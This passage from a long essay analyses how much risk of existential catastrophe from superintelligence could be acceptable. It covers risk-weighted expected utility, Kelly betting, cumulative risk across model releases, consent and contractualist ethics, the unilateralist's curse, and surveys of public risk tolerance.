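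In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. That would let Häggström cross the street without worrying about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending the world. But any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different decades, each very improbable, and a person who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider ignoring only the extremely good and bad outcomes of a gamble, which avoids this problem but still leads to an implausible kind of timidity. And people who ignored a one-in-a-million risk of extinction a million times would face a total risk of 63%.

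### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Many people would reject a gamble with a 2% or 50% risk despite its higher expected value, even though these probabilities aren't tiny. Rejecting it can be rational under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of "risk-weighted expected utility". Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains the theory with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she will certainly see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species to 49, but choosing the first seems sensible.

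Diminishing value can't explain her caution, because her hundredth bird pleases her as much as her first. Buchak explains it with a risk function, r, which converts the probability of getting something better than the worst outcome into a weight. With catastrophe worth C, success worth G and a probability p of catastrophe, the gamble is worth

C + r(1 − p) × (G − C).

If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², an even chance of something better gets a weight of only one quarter. The second reserve is then worth 25 birds, and the birdwatcher should prefer the first.

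With catastrophe worth 0 and the present course worth S, the gamble and refusal are equally good when (1 − p)² × G = S. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p* = 1 − √(S / G).

If success doubles value, the limit falls from 50% to about 29%. If success multiplies value by 35, as in Bostrom's comparison of 1,400 years with 40, it falls only from 97% to about 83%. The last column of the table uses r(x) = x¹⁰, which represents far more caution. Someone that cautious would rather see one bird for certain than take an even chance of seeing 1,000.

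| Value of success (present course = 100) | Expected value | r(x) = x² | r(x) = x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 50% | 29% | 7% |
| 3,500 | 97% | 83% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 60% |

Risk weighting can halve Aaronson's 2% quite easily, but it can't plausibly turn Bostrom's 97% into 2%. That would take an exponent of about 176, at which the birdwatcher would prefer one bird for certain to a 90% chance of seeing 100 million. Anyone who wants to refuse Bostrom's gamble at a 5% risk needs another reason, such as the value of future generations or a duty not to endanger others.

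Unless utility has an upper limit, Buchak's rule is also fanatical, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, because a large enough prize can still justify any risk short of certainty. With r(x) = x², a 99% risk of extinction is acceptable once success is worth more than 10,000 times the present course, compared with 100 times under expected utility theory.

### When extinction isn't the worst outcome

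These limits treat extinction as the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew shows that risk aversion can have the opposite effect if something worse is possible. He compares a charity that works to give humanity a long, happy future with one that works to bring humanity to a peaceful, painless end. In the best outcome, ten billion people at a time live wonderfully for a billion years. In the worst, the same number suffer for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling class. He assumes that this outcome is as bad as the happy future is good.

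He gives the happy future a probability of one in 100,000 and the miserable one a probability of one in ten million. In an expected-value calculation, the happy future therefore counts 100 times as much as the miserable one, and preventing extinction looks very valuable. But with r(x) = x², the happy future's weight shrinks to one in ten billion while the miserable future's weight grows to about one in five million, so the miserable future counts 2,000 times as much. In his model, anyone whose exponent is above 1.5 should rank the charity that hastens extinction first, doing nothing second, and the charity that prevents extinction last.

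An exponent of 1.5 represents only moderate caution. A birdwatcher with that exponent would choose seeing 36 birds for certain over a 50% chance of seeing 100. Pettigrew says many readers will think the result refutes the assumptions about value that he borrowed from people concerned with the far future. He stays agnostic about what to conclude.

The same effect can raise a Faust parameter. Suppose that success would double the value of the present course, but that staying on that course carries a 5% chance of a future as bad as the expected one is good. Suppose also that both success and extinction would rule out that bad future. By expected value, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 50% to 55%. With r(x) = x², it rises from 29% to about 37%, a larger increase, because a risk-averse person also gives extra weight to the bad outcome of staying on the present course. If the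 gamble itself might lead to permanent misery, the limit falls instead.

Pettigrew thinks his result might apply even to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. If the leader falls, all of them will be badly hurt. She has to decide whether to continue, and she can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Under Buchak's stricter principle, anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew considers this too strong, since it would let a one-in-a-million chance that the person is very cautious determine the choice.

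*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a later reply in *The Monist*, objects that today's choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have, so it is unclear whose caution should count. It also argues that risk-averse people could work directly on preventing terrible futures instead of trying to end humanity. This second point seems right, and it exposes a limitation of the model. Someone who fears a permanent tyranny could oppose it, but the model only allows people to raise the chance of extinction, lower it or do nothing.

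### Kelly bets

In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Aaronson's defense of AI with a post called "Kelly Bets on Civilization". He agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power and thought fear of new technology had often done more harm than the technology itself. But he argued that people should never stake everything on one bet, even an excellent one.

He took this advice from a rule for gamblers. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire while bets are still open. Each tip is correct only with probability q. If a winning bet doubles the stake, betting everything every time gives the highest expected wealth, but it also leads to certain ruin if the gambler never stops.

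Kelly instead chose the share of wealth, f, that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate is

q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f).

The expected logarithm of wealth after an even-money bet is highest when the gambler stakes a fraction f = 2q − 1 of their money, where q is the chance of winning. A gambler with a 75% chance of winning should bet half their money each time, and one with a 51% chance should bet 2%. Under this rule, a gambler should never bet everything unless a win is certain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no number of wins could make up for a single loss.

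Alexander used a bet with a 75% chance of doubling the stake. A gambler who starts with $1,000 and bets everything five times has about $7,600 on average, but a 76% chance of being broke. After 50 such bets, the chance of having any money left is less than one in a million. A gambler who instead bets half each time and wins three-quarters of the bets, as expected, has about $690,000 after 50.

Alexander sees science and technology as a series of excellent bets. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide turned out badly, but society mostly recovered and benefited from other inventions. Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world, however, "is betting 100%", he wrote. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, a few accidents will kill some people and everyone else will be much better off. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance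 that anyone survives is one in 1,024.

He allowed exceptions. The first vaccination, he noted, had some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everybody, and he agreed with Aaronson that it would be depressing if nobody ever built AI and humanity died of something else a century or two later. These are sensible concessions, but Kelly's formula makes no room for them. Any chance of losing everything makes the growth rate minus infinity, whether that chance is one in two or one in a trillion. And if humanity might also die out after refusing, both options score minus infinity and the formula can't rank them. (Maximin has the same trouble.)

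### A single bet that nobody can divide

Kelly said his rule applies only when gamblers can reinvest their winnings and vary the size of their bets. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and he can't reinvest what he wins, he should maximize his expected winnings by betting the whole dollar each week. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

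A single decision to launch a superintelligence fits those last two cases better than it fits Kelly's main one. Humanity can only accept or refuse the gamble, because it can't stake 2% of its existence and keep the other 98% safe. Kelly's growth rate also doesn't measure how bad extinction is compared with how good success would be. The economist Paul Samuelson objected more generally that no single strategy can be best for every utility function, as *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) summarizes. Kelly's rule is best for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and that person would refuse any risk of total loss, even in a single bet. Assuming logarithmic utility doesn't settle whether extinction is infinitely bad, which is what the two sides dispute.

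The Kelly rule does offer a useful lesson about keeping future opportunities. *Why Bet Kelly?* explains that a logarithm is often a good approximation to the value of money when many more bets will follow. A gambler who goes broke loses those bets too, just as humanity would lose every later invention in a catastrophe. But expected value can account for this loss without Kelly's formula. Suppose the present course is worth 100, success would be worth 200, and catastrophe would be worth 0. If later inventions would add 300 to both the present course and success, the break-even probability of catastrophe falls from 100/200, or 50%, to 100/500, or 20%. If they would instead double both values, it stays at 50%.

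One commenter on Alexander's post argued that the Kelly rule supports AI research because research consists of many separate projects. People can try some, see how they turn out, and then expand or slow down. This is good advice for risks with warning signs. But dividing a gamble into steps doesn't by itself reduce the danger. Twenty steps with a 0.1% risk of extinction each are together about as dangerous as one step with a 2% risk. The smaller steps are better only if people learn something between them and are willing to stop.

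Another commenter replied that refusing to develop AI is the real all-or-nothing bet, because it depends on the critics being completely right. But people can reverse a refusal later, as they can with nuclear power.

### Thirty-five releases

The Kelly argument is more useful when the same risk recurs, as in Häggström's warning about accepting a 2% risk for every new AI model. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. This falls to 49% after 35 releases and 13% after 100.

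Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, draw a stricter conclusion from the same arithmetic. Someone who survives a small risk of ruin and keeps finding it reasonable to take it again will eventually be ruined. Taleb and colleagues therefore recommend treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They restrict this rule to harm that could spread everywhere and never end. In their view, genetically modified crops could cause such harm, whereas the damage from nuclear power is comparatively limited.

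Taleb and colleagues' conclusion holds only if the gambles continue indefinitely and the risk of each one doesn't shrink too quickly. At a risk of one in 10,000 per gamble, it takes more than 6,900 gambles for ruin to become more likely than not. If the first gamble carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%. They also treat ruin as infinitely bad because it lasts forever, while assuming that all gains are finite. By the same reasoning, a benefit that lasted forever would be infinitely good, and there would be no way to weigh it against ruin.

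The risks of successive AI models are probably not independent either. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the standard way of building AI is fatally flawed, in which case the first model would kill everyone, and that otherwise all the models are safe. The total risk from 35 releases is then 2%, rather than the 51% that independent 2% risks would give. The true risk is probably in between. Surviving one release is some evidence that the next is safe, but weaker evidence if the next model is much more capable.

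A person can avoid the buildup by setting a lifetime risk budget, a maximum for all the gambles together. If the budget is 2% and there will be 35 equally risky, independent releases, each may carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. With 100 releases, the limit is 0.02%. Whoever sets the budget has to guess how many gambles there will be, including those that other companies and countries take, and decide whether risks already survived still count. If they do, surviving a 1% risk uses up half the budget, although the people then alive are in no more danger than before.

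Whether a budget or a limit per release makes more sense depends on what each release provides. By expected value, a 2% risk is worth taking if it makes the world about 2% better. If 35 releases each carry that risk and bring that benefit, the total risk is about 50% and the value of the world doubles, which is about enough to justify the risk. So a 2% limit per release is consistent with the break-even formula as long as each release brings a new benefit of that size.

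Humanity can learn the answers to its greatest questions only once. If finding them takes 35 releases, the whole series provides the benefit for which Aaronson might accept a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. Allowing 2% for each release would mean accepting that risk 35 times for the same answers. A Faust parameter therefore works better as a limit on the total risk accepted for the entire benefit than as a standard for approving each product.

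### When nobody knows the odds

Comparing a risk with a limit requires an estimate of the risk, and Häggström notes that no reliable estimates exist for the release of new AI models. Suppose a decision-maker with a 2% limit finds two experts equally credible, but one puts the risk at 50% and the other at 0.05%. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 25%, far above the limit. The geometric mean, which Aaronson jokingly used for his own forecast, is about 1.6%, which is within the limit.

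Calculating expected value requires the ordinary average of the risk estimates. An even chance that the risk is 50% adds 25 percentage points to that average, however low the other estimate is. The average falls below 2% only if the decision-maker gives the pessimist less than a 4% chance of being right. That threshold would hardly change if the optimist lowered the other estimate from 0.05% to one in a billion. When estimates are this far apart, the decision therefore depends mostly on the probability given to the pessimist's estimate.

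Applying the limit to the highest credible estimate would avoid averaging, but it would give a single alarmed expert a veto. Taleb and colleagues, like Häggström, instead put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action. They demand near-certainty that the action is safe, and argue that experience can't provide this because nobody could learn from an extinction. Under this approach, a person's exact Faust parameter is almost irrelevant, because nobody could currently prove that an advanced AI meets even a 2% limit.

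Mistakes about the odds matter most when a gamble is only slightly favorable. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) examines gamblers who follow Kelly's rule but have to estimate their chances. A gambler who believes a bet has a 52% chance of winning when the real chance is 51% stakes 4% instead of 2%, which reduces long-run growth to zero. A larger overestimate leads to losses. Cowen's game is just as sensitive, since each round would lower expected value by 2% if the real chance of doubling the Earth were 49% instead of 51%.

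Disagreement is also a reason to find out more before taking the risk. Consider again the experts who say 50% and 0.05%. If success is worth 102 and the present course 100, launching immediately has an expected value of about 76, while never launching is worth 100. If a harmless delay could reveal which expert was right, people could launch only if the optimist was. The expected value would then be about 101, which is slightly better than never launching and far better than launching immediately.

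### Answers and lives

The break-even formula also assumes that people can put answers and lives on the same scale. Some people may be unable to say whether learning why anything exists would be worth a 1% chance of extinction. If they consider the two options equally good, 1% is their Faust parameter, and lowering the risk to 0.99% should make them prefer the gamble. If they still can't choose at 0.99%, they don't regard the options as equal, and they may have no single exchange rate between knowledge and survival.

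Someone might clearly accept a risk below 0.1%, clearly refuse one above 5%, and have no settled view in between. Their Faust parameter would then be a range. Aaronson's statement that his parameter "might be as high as" 0.02 is compatible with such a range. Neither accepting nor refusing a risk within the range is a mistake, but making a series of these choices carelessly can be. A person who refused a benefit at a 1% risk and later accepted it at 4% would have quadrupled the risk for the same benefit.

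Others hold that survival always comes first, so no amount of knowledge could justify any added risk to it. They don't apply this rule to their own lives if they ever drive to a lecture, since driving carries a small risk of death. They could reply that people may risk their own safety for knowledge, but not humanity's. That position is consistent, but taken literally it would forbid almost everything, as Jonas's ban would. Anyone who makes an exception for tiny risks has accepted some exchange rate between risk and knowledge, even if they can't say what it is.

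## Who may take the risk for everyone

Having a Faust parameter of 2% doesn't give a person permission to accept that risk for anyone else. A surgeon who would accept a 2% risk of death to end her own back pain may not operate on a stranger without asking, even if the stranger's pain is just as bad. This problem is greatest for existential catastrophe, because anyone who takes the risk imposes it on all eight billion people.

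### Asking the passengers

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge asks his passengers first. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few people, perhaps none, for permission to risk their lives. Unlike the passengers, who could get out of the taxi, people cannot opt out of a risk of extinction.

Medicine has the strictest rules about consent. Plato thought that sick people should submit to physicians, and citizens to those able to govern. Most people now reject both ideas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry explains, but the usual defense of democracy doesn't carry over to medicine. Many voters together may judge better than a few experts, whereas a patient is one person without medical training who can still refuse what every doctor recommends. The patient's power to refuse must therefore rest on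 something other than good judgment, such as a right to decide what happens to one's own body.

If everyone had that veto over large projects, one objector could stop a railway, a dam or a new AI model. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He also objected that planners often can't tell exactly whom a project will affect. That isn't a problem when the danger is extinction, since it would affect everyone, but the veto is still unworkable.

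Häggström accepts this and asks for collective consent instead. He wants elections in which campaigns center on AI risk and voters understand it, but in August 2025 he saw neither. He would want such elections even if AI were certain to kill nobody, because he expects it to severely disrupt every part of the labor market. In his 2026 attack on Bostrom's paper, he was more specific about how much consent to require. Unanimity would amount to a ban, which he thought "a bit much", but he considered it reasonable to ask for a solid majority of the world's population.

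No existing institution could hold such a vote. About three in ten people are under 18, so if only adults voted, about 71% of adults would have to vote yes to reach even a bare majority of the world's population. Häggström doesn't say how large a solid majority is, or what the ballot would ask. Voters might approve of superintelligence at a 0.1% risk and reject it at 5%. They would have to rely on experts to tell them the risk, and the experts' estimates differ by far more than the gap between those two figures.

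A majority also can't consent on behalf of the minority. If two of three passengers want the driver to jump the bridge, the driver should still let the third one out first. Collective consent could give a launch the kind of legitimacy a war or a tax can have, which is weaker than the kind a patient's consent gives an operation.

### What refusal imposes

People who die while humanity waits to build superintelligence haven't agreed to wait. Bostrom counts their deaths among the harms of forgoing it, and someone with terminal cancer could fairly complain that healthy voters had taken away her only chance of survival.

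One answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A patient who needs an operation can't demand one that might blow up the hospital. On this view, the dying have a strong reason to want the gamble but no right to it, while everyone else has a right not to be exposed to it. This is a good argument for a company that decides to hold back, but a weaker one for a ban. A government that enforces a ban uses force against people who want to help and patients who want their help, so a ban needs public consent too. Aaronson made a similar point when he asked by what right anyone would take generative AI away from a world that had already tried it.

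Asking the public takes time, but the harm from waiting is fairly small compared with the risk. Even if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, about 0.8% of the population would die during a year's delay. A year of public debate would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and much of the debate could take place while developers were still building the system.

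Aaronson's other objection is historical. When people asked who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models, he replied that one could equally ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power, cars and radio. Nobody did, and few people now wish that medieval scribes could have vetoed printing. But nobody had a credible argument that a printing press might kill everyone, and countries could add speed limits and seat belts after seeing the harm cars caused. People can decide whether to consent to a technology after its release if they survive its failures. The 100 million people who had signed up for ChatGPT by then had agreed to use it, which is different from agreeing to a risk on behalf of those who hadn't.

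### The first Faustian bargain

Nuclear power, Aaronson's example of misguided caution, had its own Faustian bargain. Alvin Weinberg, a supporter who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, wrote in *Science* in 1972 that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". They offered almost inexhaustible energy from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. In return, society would have to be more vigilant, and keep its institutions going for longer, than it was used to.

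The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a cost-benefit analysis for each new reactor. Kneese (1973), an economist who had practiced the method for years, told the commission in *The Faustian Bargain* that such an analysis could not settle whether to accept Weinberg's offer. The advantages of nuclear power were easier to quantify than the hazards, so the advantages might seem more real. The method also assumes that it doesn't much matter who gains and who loses. With nuclear power, one generation would get the electricity, and its descendants would have to guard the waste for at least 200,000 years.

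Kneese concluded that physicists and economists could supply information but "cannot legitimately make the decision". He wanted Congress to make it openly, after a national debate that began in a committee with broad responsibilities rather than a technical one. This is Häggström's demand on a national scale, but Congress doesn't represent foreigners or people in the distant future.

The public has occasionally decided such a question directly. In November 1978, 50.5% of voters in an Austrian referendum opposed opening the country's first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf. The plant was already finished, and it never opened.

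A legitimate decision can still be a bad one. Kneese favored phasing out the existing reactors and relying for a time on cleaner fossil fuels, while keeping nuclear power in reserve. Weinberg (1979), in *Nuclear Energy*, warned that burning those fuels could double the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by about 2050, with drastic effects on the climate. He also thought that nuclear waste would be no more hazardous than the original uranium after about 1,000 years, so the two men's estimates of how long the burden would last differed by a factor of 200. If Congress had held the debate Kneese wanted and then taken his advice, it would have had more right to make that choice than the engineers had, but the choice might have made climate change worse.

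Weinberg took public consent seriously. He supposed that each reactor had a one-in-20,000 chance per year of a serious release of radioactivity. With 100 reactors, the world could expect such an accident every 200 years, but with 10,000 it could expect one every two years. An engineer might accept the same risk per reactor in both cases, but Weinberg didn't believe the public would, so he thought that risk had to fall as the number of reactors grew.

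### Rights against risk

Philosophers who start from individual rights have had trouble dealing with risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how slight a chance of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. He considered a rule that an act violates a person's rights once the expected harm to that person reaches a certain level, which makes the cutoff probability lower for worse harms. But if stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is not obvious where to set that level. Any level that permits driving would probably forbid Aaronson's bargain, since a 2% risk of death equals an average American's risk from road accidents over more than 150 years.

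Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those they disadvantage. His example was a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. By the same reasoning, a public that halted AI might owe the sick a much larger effort in ordinary medicine.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), doubted that people have a general claim against having risks imposed on them, separate from their claim against being harmed. If they had one, lighting a gas stove would infringe the neighbors' rights, because the stove might explode. But if people have a claim only against harm, someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger infringes no claim when the chamber is empty. A claim against harm alone would be nearly useless against a risk of extinction, because a successful launch would infringe nobody's claim and a failed one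 would leave nobody to press a claim.

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh one person's serious loss. If complaints depend on what actually happens to people, the theory forbids nearly all large projects, because nearly all of them eventually kill someone.

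In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) argues for judging each person's complaint by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In his best-known example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick thinks the second vaccine is justifiable to every child, including those it fails to save, because it gives each of them better prospects.

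Critics have objected that this reasoning could permit much riskier policies than people now tolerate, as long as each person's prospects improve. In Bostrom's simplest model, for example, developing AI improves almost everyone's prospects even at a 90% risk of extinction. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a theory like Frick's can't explain why the eventual victims of a useful but risky practice should receive compensation. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so the gamble would have to be fair to everyone in advance.

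Imposing a risk on other people is fairer when they share the benefit. Drivers endanger one another, but most of them also get to drive. AI developers would die with everyone else in a catastrophe, but they may still be untrustworthy judges of the risk because they may gain far more from success. Bostrom mentions profits and glory. Suppose the present course is worth 100 to everybody, catastrophe is worth 0, and success is worth 102 to most people but 150 to a developer. The developer would then break even at a 33% probability of catastrophe, and most people at 2%. For someone who gains nothing from success, the break-even probability is zero. Even people whose prospects improve may resent not being asked.

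### Those with less time

Bostrom acknowledges that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. If the alternative is never launching, age hardly matters. By his simplest formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of up to 99.3%, and someone with 60 years left should accept up to 95.7%. Age matters much more when the question is how long to wait. The added risk worth taking to have superintelligence a year sooner is roughly a person's chance of dying in that year, which is about 10% for many people in their late eighties and about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

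Frick's approach would favor the old. Suppose a launch now carries a 5% risk of extinction, a launch in ten years would carry 1%, and success gives everyone 1,400 more years of life. An old woman with a one-in-five chance of surviving the decade can expect 1,330 more years if the launch is now and about 280 if it is later. A healthy 20-year-old man can expect 1,330 if it is now and about 1,385 if it is later. By waiting, she loses about 1,050 expected years and he gains about 55. If there are at least twenty people like him for each one like her, waiting gives the larger total. But a contractualist who compares complaints one at a time would still have to launch now, because her complaint is larger than that of any one young person. Contractualism is designed to protect individuals from the majority, but in a case like this it can require everyone to accept a higher risk of extinction.

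People whose lives are hard also have less to lose. If success would give people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe for launching now rather than never is 33%. It rises to 67% for someone whose present life is half as good as life would be afterward. Bostrom adds that many policy analysts give extra weight to the worst off, which favors launching even earlier. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

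Giving priority to the worst off favors launching superintelligence sooner only on some views of who the worst off are. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim to priority, because a failed launch could deprive them of the normal lifespan that the old have already had. It would therefore be best to wait considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness, loneliness and lost independence, which superintelligence might cure.

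He may be right about that, but his argument about the poor holds only if the benefits of haste reach them, and he leaves most questions about who gets what out of his paper. If new treatments took twenty years to reach poor countries, people there would bear the full risk at launch, and many would die before the treatments arrived. Some of their willingness to gamble would also come from poverty that richer people could relieve without endangering anyone.

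### Combining thresholds

When people's limits differ, a group needs a rule for combining them. Suppose five developers could each launch the same system. The highest risks they would accept are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%, and they all agree that the actual risk is 5%.

| Rule | The group's limit | Decision at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may veto (lowest threshold) | 0.1% | Wait |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.5% | Wait |
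| Majority vote (median) | 1% | Wait |
| Average threshold | 4.7% | Wait |
| Anyone may launch (highest threshold) | 20% | Launch |

The most tolerant developer largely determines the average, which would permit a launch with a 4% risk even though four of the five oppose it. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since the fifth developer could raise the result to about 21% by claiming to accept any risk, however high. The geometric mean, about 1.1%, is less sensitive to high thresholds, but a single threshold of zero reduces it to zero, so one developer could veto any launch that carries risk.

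Exaggeration doesn't affect the median, but the median doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake, so three healthy people with a mild preference for waiting can outvote two who will die before the wait is over. Requiring a larger majority, as Häggström would, lowers the limit and makes that problem worse. It also better protects people who don't want to gamble, which seems the right priority if the gamble could kill them and they can't opt out.

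### The unilateralist's curse

If each of the five developers can launch alone, the one who accepts a 20% risk will go ahead, whatever the group votes and however cautious the other four are. More developers with the ability to launch can raise the effective limit on risk but never lower it. A sixth who accepted 30%, for example, would raise it for everyone.

Something similar happens even when everyone is equally cautious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but make mistakes about what that is. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides. Suppose all five developers had a limit of 2% but estimated the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 15%. The developer with the 1% estimate would launch, probably because that estimate was too low. In 1859 many people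 could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm.

In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a person acting alone has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With five people, the chance that at least one does so is

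1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%.

A veto has the opposite fault. If the project's true value is +1, the chance that at least one of the five wrongly blocks it is also 58%. A majority vote goes wrong only about 3% of the time in either case, because at least three people have to make the same mistake.

People who can't hold a vote can still correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when they estimate the value to be above 1, rather than above zero. A developer who alone thinks a launch is safe enough should take the others' refusal as a sign of having underestimated the danger. But this corrects only mistakes about the facts. The developer who knowingly accepts a 20% risk has made none, so the others would need an agreement or a law to stop the launch.

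Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissenters who ignored their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, cites this concession as a reason to welcome such acts. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so they benefited from a push toward independent action. The historical record also can't include an act that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

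Who gets a vote also matters. The simplest rule is to give one to everyone able to launch. Bostrom and colleagues note that this excludes people who could have gained that ability but stopped because they thought the project was a bad idea. Someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it, so the median developer probably accepts more risk than the median person. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a country that would go ahead regardless of the result should have a vote.

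In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. It prevented the boldest laboratory from deciding for the others, but it left the decision with scientists. Kneese had argued in 1973 that specialists had no right to make such choices for society.

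## What risk people say they would accept

Häggström wants a majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, but few researchers have asked people what risk they would accept. Pollsters usually ask whether AI worries people or whether governments should regulate it, and psychologists have asked how bad extinction would be. An Australian survey comes closest to measuring what risk people would accept, because it offered them definite benefits in exchange for a stated risk.

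### One percent for twenty more years

Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. The median tolerance was therefore about 1% or less. The article doesn't report the highest risk the other half would accept.

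It also doesn't define "catastrophe", a word researchers use for very different events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, the word covers anything that kills over a million people or does over $100 billion in damage, which one bad hurricane can do. Refusing a 1% risk of such an event would be far more cautious than refusing a 1% risk of extinction.

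Even if the respondents had extinction in mind, half were much more cautious than their own life expectancy would justify. In Bostrom's simplest model, a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33% to gain another 20. The respondents may have cared about future generations or objected to gambling with other people's lives. Some may not have believed the offer, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

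Four in five respondents also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. The ten-year delay reduces the risk by 0.45 percentage points per year. Someone who counts only existing people, and expects superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths, should want a reduction of about 0.8 points for each year of waiting, so by that calculation the delay is too long. Most respondents probably didn't expect AI to save their lives. Their answers don't show the highest risk they would accept, because a person who would wait ten years to reduce a 5% risk might still accept that risk if waiting didn't help.

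Of them, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher, yet about half the respondents did not rule it out when the question included something in return. People will naturally ask for airline safety when they don't appear to have to give anything up for it.

Noetel's figures don't show how many of the more tolerant half of the public would accept a 2% risk from AI, the lowest expert estimate he cites. So he goes a little too far in concluding that even that estimate is far above what the public will tolerate.

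On the personal website *should we build asi*, Kruger asks visitors to imagine a global vote on building superintelligence, with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of human extinction. In the utopia, AI cures all diseases, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. A vote shows only whether someone's tolerance is above or below 10%, and visitors to such a site are unlikely to represent the public. But the question states both outcomes and their odds clearly, so a proper study could use similar wording, show each respondent a randomly chosen risk, and find the level at which support falls below half.

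### Polls of worry and regulation

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The poll result doesn't show how much risk people would accept, because those who are concerned may still accept the risk and those who aren't may not know how large it is.

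Asking people to weigh risks against benefits doesn't show how much risk they would accept either. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said that AI's risks to society outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Someone who would tolerate a 10% risk but expects 20% could give that answer, and so could someone who would tolerate 0.1% but expects 1%. The increase since 2024 may mean that people see more danger, less benefit, or both, without any change in the risk they would accept.

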